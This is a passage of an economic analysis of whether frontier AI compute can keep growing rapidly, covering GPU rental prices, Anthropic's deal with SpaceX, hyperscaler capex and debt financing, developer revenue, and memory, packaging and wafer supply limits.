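- A B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, by the implied price in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Advertised prices overstate what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price of an H100 in mid-October at $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 for transactions. Prices have still clearly risen, and if the series are roughly comparable, most of the rise for Blackwell chips came after August.

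In January, a B200 and an H100 cost about the same to rent per unit of compute, since a B200 provides roughly 2.5 H100e and rented for roughly 2.5 times as much. By November, a B200 cost about $3.80 per H100e-hour, well above the October transaction price of an H100. Buyers are probably paying for Blackwell's advantage in running AI agents, which H100e doesn't measure.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) suggests why rents rose. The number of tokens AI services process has been growing about 10× a year, while the world's capacity to produce them, for a model of fixed size, grows about 3.4×. The token count is a rough proxy for compute demand, because it mixes large models with small ones.

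Developers can't quickly get many existing chips by bidding more for them. SemiAnalysis calls five-year contracts typical, and sales have grown so fast that very few contracts are old enough to expire. If sales of new capacity grow 2.5× a year, only about 1% of all capacity ever sold is more than five years old.

Those contracts do much more to protect other users' existing chips than their share of the world's compute. Users other than the top two had about 13 million H100e at the end of 2025. If they kept all of those chips while the world's compute grew 2.5× a year, the chips would make up 13% of the total two years later. The top two therefore gain or lose share mainly by competing for new chips.

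### Taking over a rival's data centre

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the main exception. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built to train its own models. Two weeks later Anthropic added newer GB200 chips in Colossus 2 to the deal, as HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings. In June, SpaceX gave the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, for about 325,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 holds about 230,000 of those. If the other 95,000 are GB200s, the total is about 516,000 H100e, and a month has about 730 hours:

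$1.25 billion ÷ (516,000 × 730) ≈ $3.30 per H100e-hour

That is more than twice the $1.30 to $1.60 of long contracts in August 2025.

In September IT之家 put the maximum value of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX at $84.5 billion. According to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), Anthropic had agreed by October to pay up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery, which it expects in December. At $3.30 to $4.50 per H100e-hour (the upper figure is roughly what Google pays SpaceX), $3.1 billion a month rents 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e. The world will have about 40 million running at the end of 2026 if the total grows 2.5×. The deal, the biggest known takeover of a rival's compute, would therefore add two or three percentage points to Anthropic's share of the world total.

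SpaceX had unusual reasons to agree. It had struggled with latency and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Renting also turned out to pay well. By November SpaceX was making more than half its money from Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), and Elon Musk was sidelining some of the company's own AI projects.

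IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors in May that it had enough capacity left for its own models, but its deal with Anthropic has since more than doubled. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will have about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, and Colossus 1 would bring the total to 2.1 million. Anthropic's share and the 280,000 H100e that Google rents would leave SpaceXAI with between 0.5 and 0.9 million, compared with 0.6 million at the end of 2025. It would keep more if Musk meets his target of over a million GPUs by the end of 2026.

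Anthropic could also lose what it gained this way. From early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Musk has said that SpaceX asked for the short term, and SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers.

### Building one's own

Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning chips instead of renting them. Anthropic has come close to owning Google's TPUs. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 Reconstructed From the Record* describes a plan in which a separate company borrows about $36 billion, buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic.

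A developer that owns its chips avoids the cloud company's profit margin and the risk that the company will favour another customer. But ownership doesn't increase the supply of chips, so a developer that buys a million TPUs takes as much of the world's new capacity as one that rents them.

### Rivals and governments

The other leading developers want the same new capacity. Meta signed cloud contracts worth about $40 billion in October 2025 alone, and one of its deals, with CoreWeave, lasts until the end of 2031. Google rents chips to Anthropic but also rents some from SpaceX, so it evidently wants more than it has. It could keep more of its TPUs for DeepMind, although it expects just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also bid against each other, which raises the price of additional capacity without raising their combined share.

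National programmes put some chips out of reach. In 2025, Nvidia earned 15% of its data-centre revenue from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States promote. But private companies own many of the sites, and a Canadian or French neocloud might well rent its chips to an American developer.

American export controls partly help the top two by keeping Chinese companies from buying the best chips. But as of early 2026 the rules let those companies rent such chips abroad, and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is an Oracle customer. The United States has also licensed sales of the H200 to China, which would make China a large buyer again if the chips are shipped in volume.

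### Could the share stop rising soon?

Demand for other models could keep the top two from gaining a much larger share. Epoch AI acknowledges that demand for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's may also be surging, that these models are not far behind in quality, and that DeepMind and Meta remain serious competitors. Rental prices for old chips are some further evidence of demand from outside the leading developers. Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January, and the leading developers are probably not bidding for it, since they mostly add new chips. Some bidders may be customers who couldn't get newer chips, but they are still willing to pay for compute.

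How much compute a developer can win from its rivals depends largely on how much more it earns from each chip. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. If the two models need similar amounts of compute per token, Anthropic earns five times as much from each chip and can outbid any company that serves Kimi. Opus may need much more compute per token, which would make the advantage smaller. Outsiders can't tell how large it is because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models.

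Cheap models could also process most of the world's tokens without using most of its compute. Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users towards smaller models, which need less compute per token. The opposing case is therefore stronger for market share than for compute share. It would be much stronger if open-weight models caught up on the coding and agent work that brings in the top two's revenue, because customers would have little reason to pay five times as much.

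### A ceiling on the share

The following range is a judgement, because no data establish how large the top two's share could become. It assumes that Google's internal services, Meta's recommendation systems and Chinese companies keep their combined share of about 15%. The top two can then gain share only from the other cloud users and everyone else (47% together) and from the three rival labs (20%).

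| Case | Part taken of the 47% | Part taken of the rival labs' 20% | Top two's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and rivals hold up well | one third | none | 34% |
| Middle | half | one quarter | 47% |
| The top two keep outbidding others | three quarters | one half | 63% |

A reasonable range is 35% to 65%, and a value just under half is most likely. The share could be near the low end if customers treat models as interchangeable. The high end requires more owners of compute to decide, as SpaceX did, that renting it to a leading developer pays better than competing with that developer. Dylan Patel's forecasts for 2028 imply a share of about 60%, near the top of the range.

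If the top two's share keeps growing by a third each year from 18%, it will reach 35% in the spring of 2028 and 65% in the middle of 2030.

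## Testing whether the money can keep up

Once OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute stops rising, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the world's new capacity also grows 4× a year. Growth in new capacity is growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance, so the spending this requires follows from a division:

required growth in spending = growth in new capacity ÷ growth in price-performance

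AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, spending must grow 3.1× a year (4 ÷ 1.3) for new capacity to grow 4× a year, and 1.9× a year to sustain the recent 2.5×. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that the hyperscalers' capex has grown only about 1.7× a year since that release in March 2023.

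| Yearly gain in price-performance | Spending growth needed for 2.5× | Needed for 3× | Needed for 4× | New capacity growth that 1.7× spending buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 2.3× | 2.7× | 3.6× | 1.9× |
| 1.3× | 1.9× | 2.3× | 3.1× | 2.2× |
| 1.5× | 1.7× | 2.0× | 2.7× | 2.6× |

The capex trend can sustain 2.5× annual growth in compute if price-performance improves 1.5× a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49× for the period since 2023. The longer-run rate of 1.3× would be too slow. Sustaining 4× growth would require price-performance to improve 2.4× every year, which isn't plausible.

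### What a dollar buys

Most gains in price-performance come from new chip generations. In Epoch AI's sales data, an A100, Nvidia's main AI chip in early 2022, cost $12,000 for about 0.32 H100e, or $38,000 per H100e. An H100 cost $25,000, and a GB200 costs $37,000 for 2.53 H100e, or $14,600 per H100e. From the A100 in 2022 to the GB200 in 2025, compute per dollar grew 2.6×, or 1.38× a year.

Google pays much less for its own chips because the price doesn't include Nvidia's profit margin. In the same data, a TPU v6e cost Google about $4,100 in 2024, or $4,400 per H100e. If buyers shifted towards such chips, average price-performance would rise faster for a few years, until the shift was complete. However, Google's cost isn't the price that an outside customer pays.

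Rising memory costs have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that high-bandwidth memory accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. The share rose partly because newer chips carry more memory, but the current shortage has also given suppliers more power to raise prices. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports a record margin of 72% at Samsung, which expects the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027.

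The effect on chip prices depends on how much of the price goes to components. Suppose a third does. Memory then makes up about 21% of the chip's price, so doubling memory prices would raise the chip's price by 21% if the maker passed on the full increase. That would shrink a yearly gain of 1.3× to less than 1.1× (1.3 ÷ 1.21). This would be a one-time loss unless memory prices kept rising, and Nvidia could absorb some of it by accepting a lower margin.

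So far, the gain seems to have held up fairly well. New capacity grew roughly 2.2× in the year to mid-2026, while hyperscaler capex was growing 1.7× to 1.9× a year, which implies a gain of 1.2× to 1.3×. This check is partly circular, because Epoch AI uses estimated chip prices to calculate new capacity. It also assumes that other buyers' spending grew as fast as the hyperscalers'. A gain of 1.3× still looks reasonable as an average over several years, but the gain could be close to 1.1× in a single year with expensive memory and no new chip generation.

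The rise in GPU rents gives cloud companies more reason to invest, because it increases their income from chips without changing what they pay for them.

### From $1 trillion in 2027 to 2030

Epoch AI suggests perhaps $1 trillion as a starting point for AI capex in 2027. It also says $1 trillion is almost 1% of world output, so the table uses $110 trillion for current world output.

| Path | Capex growth | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 capex as a share of current world output |
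|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' trend continues | 1.7× | $1.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $4.9 trillion | 4% |
| New capacity grows 2.5× | 1.9× | $1.9 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $7.1 trillion | 6% |
| New capacity grows 4× | 3.1× | $3.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $29 trillion | 26% |

The world currently invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to factories. On the last path, AI alone would need that much by 2030. Even if world output grows 5% a year from 2027, AI would still need 23% of it in 2030.

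The last path looks unrealistic as early as 2028. Analysts cited by S&P Global (2026) expect the five hyperscalers to account for 52% of all capex by S&P 500 companies in 2028, up from 30% in 2025. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a consensus forecast of $1.2 trillion for hyperscalers' capex that year. Together, these figures imply about $2.3 trillion for the whole S&P 500, less than the $3.1 trillion that AI alone would need.

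The first two paths are far above what analysts expect, though they aren't impossible in the same way. In Vanguard's figures, hyperscaler capex rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If total AI spending followed that pattern and price-performance kept improving 1.3× a year, new capacity would grow only about 1.3× a year after 2027.

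But analysts have been too cautious before. Their forecast for 2026 spending rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). A flat forecast for 2029 probably reflects analysts' reluctance to extrapolate more than the companies' plans. The forecast for 2027 deserves more weight because the companies are already ordering equipment. It implies that spending will grow about 1.4× from 2026. If each dollar buys 1.3× as much computing power as the year before, new capacity would grow only 1.8×.

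Capex estimates also provide a check on Dylan Patel's gigawatt forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion of capex. The 50 GW that Patel supposes the world will add in 2027 would then cost $1.9 trillion, almost twice the assumed $1 trillion. Some of that spending could fall in 2026, since companies pay for buildings and equipment before using them, and smaller builders contribute too. But his 2027 figure appears plausible only if data centres cost much less than Epoch AI estimates or capex is much higher than analysts expect.

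### The hyperscalers' cash

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres with the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared their capex with their operating cash flow, the cash from running a business before any investment. It fitted trends to quarterly filings since the second quarter of 2023 and found that capex was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

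Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was passing it in June. On these trends, Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Starting the cash-flow trend at an earlier quarter moves the combined date by only a quarter or so. The analysis counts only cash payments, so it leaves out equipment that companies obtain through finance leases, which require little cash at signing but commit them to future payments.

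Results for the third quarter suggest that the squeeze has arrived:

- Amazon spent $77.3 billion on capex, some $20 billion more than analysts expected. Over twelve months its capex exceeded its operating cash flow by $42.4 billion, whereas a year earlier it had $14.8 billion left over, as *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports.
- Meta's capex exceeded its operating cash flow for the first time, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, an article on a German investor site. That is about a year earlier than Epoch AI's trend implied.
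- Microsoft cut its capex plan for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion.

Companies can still borrow. The five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The same article cites a Bank of America forecast that capex will reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than operating cash flow. Alphabet has also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

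A shortfall of $163 billion looks manageable, since it is less than the companies borrowed in nine months of 2026. By 2030 it wouldn't be. Bank of America's figures imply operating cash flow of about $1 trillion in 2027. If this grows 23% a year, it reaches $1.9 trillion in 2030, and the companies would have to find the rest elsewhere:

- $3 trillion in that year alone if capex stays on its 1.7× trend
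- $5 trillion if new capacity grows 2.5× a year
- $27 trillion if new capacity grows 4× a year

Even the first figure is about ten times the 2026 pace of bond sales. The calculation attributes all AI capex to the hyperscalers. Others pay for some of it, but many have less cash to spare. SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius together plan to invest about $150 billion in 2026.

Cash flow may grow faster than 23% if the new data centres earn good returns. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's Azure, and it doubled at Google Cloud. But investors reacted badly to some of these results. Alphabet's shares fell 12% in a day, their worst fall ever, and Amazon's also dropped. Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but they haven't yet stopped Amazon, the largest spender, which still expects to spend "meaningfully more"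 in 2027.

### The developers' revenue

Ultimately, the people and companies that use AI have to pay for the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It grew more than fourfold in 2025 and another 3.5× in the first eight months of 2026.

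When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, but OpenAI records only its share. This difference helped cause a false report in September that OpenAI's run rate had reached $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that the run rate was roughly $50 billion and that investors had applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI.

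Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The third-quarter figure is an annual rate of $68 billion, which brings the two companies' combined rate to about $118 billion.

Anthropic's revenue also covers much more of its compute bill than it used to. In 2025 the company spent $1.60 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. That fell to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third, when the company bought expensive short-term capacity. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss was much larger, at $104 billion in nine months, but most of that came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and derivatives, according to Mint's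 *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's ability to pay for chips.

Anthropic's commitments have also grown. The amended filing lists about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that they run until 2045. Spread evenly, the payments would be about $47 billion a year, which Anthropic could afford at its current revenue. But many of its contracts last ten years or less, so the payments are probably much larger in the early years. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup the spending.

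### How lenders financed Anthropic's buildout

Developers can also build with other people's money by committing to long-term payments that lenders will rely on. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan, with $34.5 billion for TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for data centres.

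The TPU financing works in four steps:

1. Investors, led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs, lend money to AI XPV Platform, a company created for this transaction.
2. AI XPV buys the TPU racks as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom then covers what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

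Using a separate company keeps the lease, the racks and the debt together, so lenders know exactly what they are lending against. Broadcom benefits because it supplies the TPUs, and it doesn't have to put up the purchase price. The debt comes in three tranches, or slices with different claims on the money:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
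| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 lenders are also repaid first.

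The data centres have a similar arrangement, with Google as the guarantor. At each of five sites, a project company borrows money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which provides the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the loss.

At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has promised to complete the buildings, and Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease. Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, it received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75% despite the guarantee, which suggests lenders see real risks. Construction could run late, for example, and Google's support has conditions and limits.

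Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute growth in the near term. The timing supports this view, because lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged, and a company with several times the revenue should be able to borrow more. The B lenders also accepted Anthropic's risk without a guarantee from Broadcom.

But the unguaranteed debt is only 13% of the TPU financing. The rest depends on Broadcom, whose capacity to guarantee debt is also limited. Broadcom, Apollo and the asset manager Blackstone want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW of deployments by 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost as much as $690 billion. Guarantees on the same scale would expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion, less whatever the developers had already repaid. Lenders might accept smaller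 guarantees after the developers have made reliable payments for a few years, but that record doesn't exist yet.

The collateral is also worth least when lenders most need it. If Anthropic stopped paying because demand for AI had fallen, many other companies would probably be trying to sell or rent out chips at the same time. The racks could then sell for much less than they would during a shortage, and Broadcom would have to cover a larger loss.

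The deal therefore shows that lenders would finance one $50 billion buildout, but not that they would finance a series of larger ones. If a developer's yearly spending started at $50 billion and grew 3.1× a year, it would reach about $150 billion in the second year, $470 billion in the third and $1.5 trillion in the fourth. Each step would need more lenders, larger guarantees and more revenue to make the payments credible.

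### Will revenue justify the spending?

Depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, gives a rough idea of the revenue needed. On the 1.7× path, starting from the $770 billion for 2026 in the trend from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capex from 2026 to 2030 totals about $11.3 trillion. If everything lasts five years, depreciation in 2030 is about $2.3 trillion. An estimate cited by You and Bye has the whole generative AI market approaching $200 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow from there by about 1.8× a year for four years just to match that depreciation. If new capacity grows 4× a year instead, depreciation reaches $8.7 trillion and revenue would have to grow 2.6× a year.

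These figures omit electricity, staff and profit, all of which raise the true requirement. But buildings last longer than five years, and companies earn money from some AI hardware through advertising or other products outside the generative AI market, both of which lower it.

You and Bye describe how revenue growth would normally slow as an industry matures, from 3× a year to 2×, then 1.5×, then 1.2× to 1.3×. If each stage lasted one year and the last were 1.25×, revenue would grow 11-fold in four years, to about $2.3 trillion. That would only just cover depreciation on the capex trend and fall far short on the 4× path. If growth instead dropped immediately to 2×, then to 1.5×, then to 1.25× for two years, revenue would reach only about $0.9 trillion. Investors would presumably cut spending well before then.

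OpenAI's history is one reason to expect revenue growth to slow. Its revenue grew more than tenfold after the launch of ChatGPT, then tripled in 2024. Coding agents may have caused a similar one-time surge since late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but then took around four months to double again, although You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain for precise comparisons. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 2.4× in the second quarter and 1.5× in the third.

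The slowdown isn't clear evidence that demand is running out. Growth of 1.5× a quarter is still more than 4× a year, and Anthropic's shortage of compute may have held back its revenue. If each improvement in the models opens up new kinds of work, new surges in demand could begin before the old ones fade. According to You and Bye, this could happen if AI moves from coding to large projects or to office work in general.

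Anthropic's customer figures are more ambiguous. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers spend roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This shows that they find the models useful enough to keep using them more. But a ninefold increase is much easier when AI is a small part of a company's budget, and few customers could repeat it many times. Some revenue may also come from developers who use Claude's outputs to train competing models, which Anthropic is trying to limit.

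S&P Global describes an investment cycle in which spending continues until the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it, after which spending falls for a time. Growth in AI spending could therefore slow while revenue is still rising quickly, if revenue grows more slowly than companies expected when they ordered their data centres.

Even revenue growth of 3× a year can't last very long. You and Bye calculate, "very naively", that the two companies' revenue would equal the current world economy in about six years. Starting from $105 billion and taking world output as $110 trillion,

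ln(110,000 ÷ 105) ÷ ln 3 = 6.3 years

The calculation shows that either growth slows within about six years or AI transforms the world economy. It doesn't show which is more likely, and it gives no reason to expect a slowdown in the next year or two. Revenue and world output also aren't quite comparable, because world output counts only the value each company adds, while a developer's revenue includes money it passes on to cloud companies and chip makers.

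Spending growth of 3.1× a year would have to stop at least as soon. AI capex that starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and grows at that rate would reach about $90 trillion in 2031. It would pass current world output in 2032, the same year the two companies' revenue would if it grew 3× a year.

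## Testing whether chips, memory and power can keep up

Money buys compute only if factories can make the chips and data centres can get the electricity to run them. New capacity grows when makers ship more chips, better chips, or both:

growth of new capacity = growth in the number of chips × growth in capacity per chip

According to sales data from Epoch AI, Nvidia and Google together sold about 1.4 million AI chips in the first three quarters of 2023, with a total capacity of 0.75 million H100e. In the same period of 2024 they sold 4.2 million, with a capacity of 2.5 million H100e. The number of chips grew 2.9×, while average capacity per chip grew only 1.15×. Nvidia's next generation of chips hadn't arrived yet, and sales of the H20, a slower chip for China, held the average down.

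Better chips contribute more over longer periods. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that performance per chip has grown roughly 1.6× a year since 2015. At that rate, growing new capacity 2.5× a year takes 1.6 times as many chips as the year before, and growing it 4× takes 2.5 times as many. Future gains may be smaller, because some past gains came from using fewer bits for each number, and AI chips already use only 8 or even 4, which leaves little room for further cuts.

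Better chips also tend to need more material. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, but it has about twice as much silicon. A B300 has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory next to the processor, compared with 80 GB on an H100. That is 3.6 times the memory for about 2.5 times the operations. The useful question for each input is therefore how much of it an H100e needs:

required growth of an input = growth of new capacity ÷ growth in H100e per unit of that input

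Component spending gives a rough measure of how much memory and logic (the silicon that does the calculations) new capacity needs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four largest American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. About $20 billion of the increase went to HBM, so HBM spending grew about 2.7×, from roughly $12 billion to $32 billion. Logic spending grew 2.4×, staying at 13% to 14% of the total. New capacity grew 2.7×, so each H100e needed about as much HBM spending as before and about 12% less logic spending. Assuming constant prices, quadrupling new capacity would take about 4 times as much HBM and 3.5 times as many logic wafers, the silicon discs that makers cut into chips.

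### Growth by diversion

A chip needs all of its inputs, so the slowest one limits production. But AI's use of an input can grow much faster than the input's total output, as long as other industries use most of it. AI companies simply outbid them. This is the same arithmetic as a developer's share of world compute. If AI takes a share *a* of an input and total output grows by a factor *m* in a year, the most that AI's use can grow in that year is

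largest possible growth = *m* ÷ *a*

which would leave nothing for anyone else. The table assumes that output of each input grows 1.5×. The shares are those of the four American designers in 2025.

| Input | AI's share of output | Largest possible growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging at TSMC | 80–85% | about 1.8× |
| High-bandwidth memory | over 90% | under 1.7× |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | 11–12% | about 13× |

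AI has nearly used up the room for diversion in packaging and HBM. It still has a lot of room in logic wafers, but that can disappear quickly. Suppose wafer output grows 1.25× a year and AI's use of wafers grows 2.2× a year, enough for 2.5× growth in new capacity if H100e per wafer improves by about 15% a year:

| Year | AI's share of wafers | Growth of wafers for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | |
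| 2026 | 21% | 1.12× |
| 2027 | 37% | 1.00× |
| 2028 | 65% | 0.69× |
| 2029 | 115% | |

Makers of phones and computers would see little effect in 2026, would get no additional wafers in 2027 and would lose almost a third of their supply in 2028. In 2029, AI would need more wafers than the industry makes. If new capacity grew 4× a year instead, AI would need 93% of all leading-edge wafers in 2027.

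### Advanced packaging

Packaging joins the logic and memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, does this with a process called CoWoS. It places the two side by side on a thin silicon layer full of short connections. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its output, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%.

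Packaging can still hold up individual companies. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes CoWoS supply as tight but easing, yet reports that a shortage led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million. Customers have some alternatives, such as Intel's EMIB process. TSMC acknowledges that rivals offer competitive prices in some cases, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

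### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main bottleneck in 2025. American export controls initially eased the shortage for American buyers by cutting off Chinese buyers. Samsung alone had shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December 2024. But by the second half of 2025, the four chip designers were buying nearly all the HBM available.

Three companies make HBM: SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. They can make more by diverting production from ordinary computer memory (DRAM), because HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips. But a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and CNAS reports that AI already accounts for most DRAM demand.

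董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that SK hynix's chief financial officer expects the DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027. If AI's share of all DRAM rose from 55% to 65% that year, its memory supply would grow only about 1.5× (1.25 × 65 ÷ 55). The starting share is an assumption, and HBM could grow faster than AI's other memory. But growing new compute capacity 2.5× would still be difficult without reducing the memory per H100e.

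Chip designers have apparently begun to do that. Some of SK hynix's customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are switching from HBM stacks with 12 layers to stacks with 8, so the same number of memory chips makes 1.5 times as many stacks. SK hynix says the purpose is to build more AI processors from a limited supply of HBM, and that larger memory chips will make up for much of the lost capacity per stack. The switch can raise growth in H100e for a year or two, but the new processors may be less suited to long agent tasks.

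All three makers expect the shortage to last. Micron's chief executive has said supply will remain well short of demand for the foreseeable future, and Samsung expects the gap to widen in 2027. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers want more than twice the HBM it can supply (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). But firm contracts cover only just over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The rest depends partly on negotiations, and memory makers benefit when customers expect a shortage. Still, SK hynix's operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026 suggests the shortage is real.

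### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has called his company's wafer supply the bottleneck, even though AI's small share of wafers makes logic look like the least urgent problem. That share, 11% to 12%, covers two generations of manufacturing, 5 nm and 3 nm, but AI chips are now moving to 3 nm, the process for Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUv7. If 3 nm makes up half of leading-edge capacity, moving all AI chips there would double their share of the wafers they can use. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have been near or above 100% since late that year.

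Outbidding phone makers is also harder than the arithmetic implies, because TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even when AI companies would pay more. It reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for additional capacity. In March 2026, Nvidia freed some capacity for Rubin by moving TSMC production away from the older H200 when sales to China stalled.

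TSMC is expanding on a large scale. In October 2026 Wei said that the company had nearly 25 projects under construction worldwide, as 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports. The main additions at the leading edge are:

- capacity for 2 nm, the newest process, which TSMC expects to more than double in 2027
- a second factory in Arizona, which should start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned
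- another 3 nm factory in Tainan, due in the first half of 2028
- a second factory in Japan, also for 3 nm chips and due in 2028

The 2 nm expansion could help AI even before AI chips use that process, because phone makers that move to 2 nm free up capacity on the 3 nm lines. But customers have booked 2 nm capacity through 2028, according to CNAS, so the benefit is limited.

HBM is probably the tightest input now. Chip designers are spreading their memory over more processors, which they would have little reason to do if wafers were scarcer than memory. Epoch AI also judged in May 2026 that logic had been less of a constraint than memory but would become a more serious one over the next few years. In the same month, CNAS considered both particularly tight. The next bottleneck is most likely to be 3 nm wafers, perhaps as early as 2027, when AI's share of them could be triple its 2025 level.

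### How much electricity 4× a year would need

OpenAI's compute per watt has improved about 1.34× a year, so its electricity use grows more slowly than its compute. At that rate, if compute grows 4× a year, power must grow about 3× a year (4 ÷ 1.34). According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by roughly 40% a year, but a fleet that keeps its old chips improves more slowly than the newest chip.

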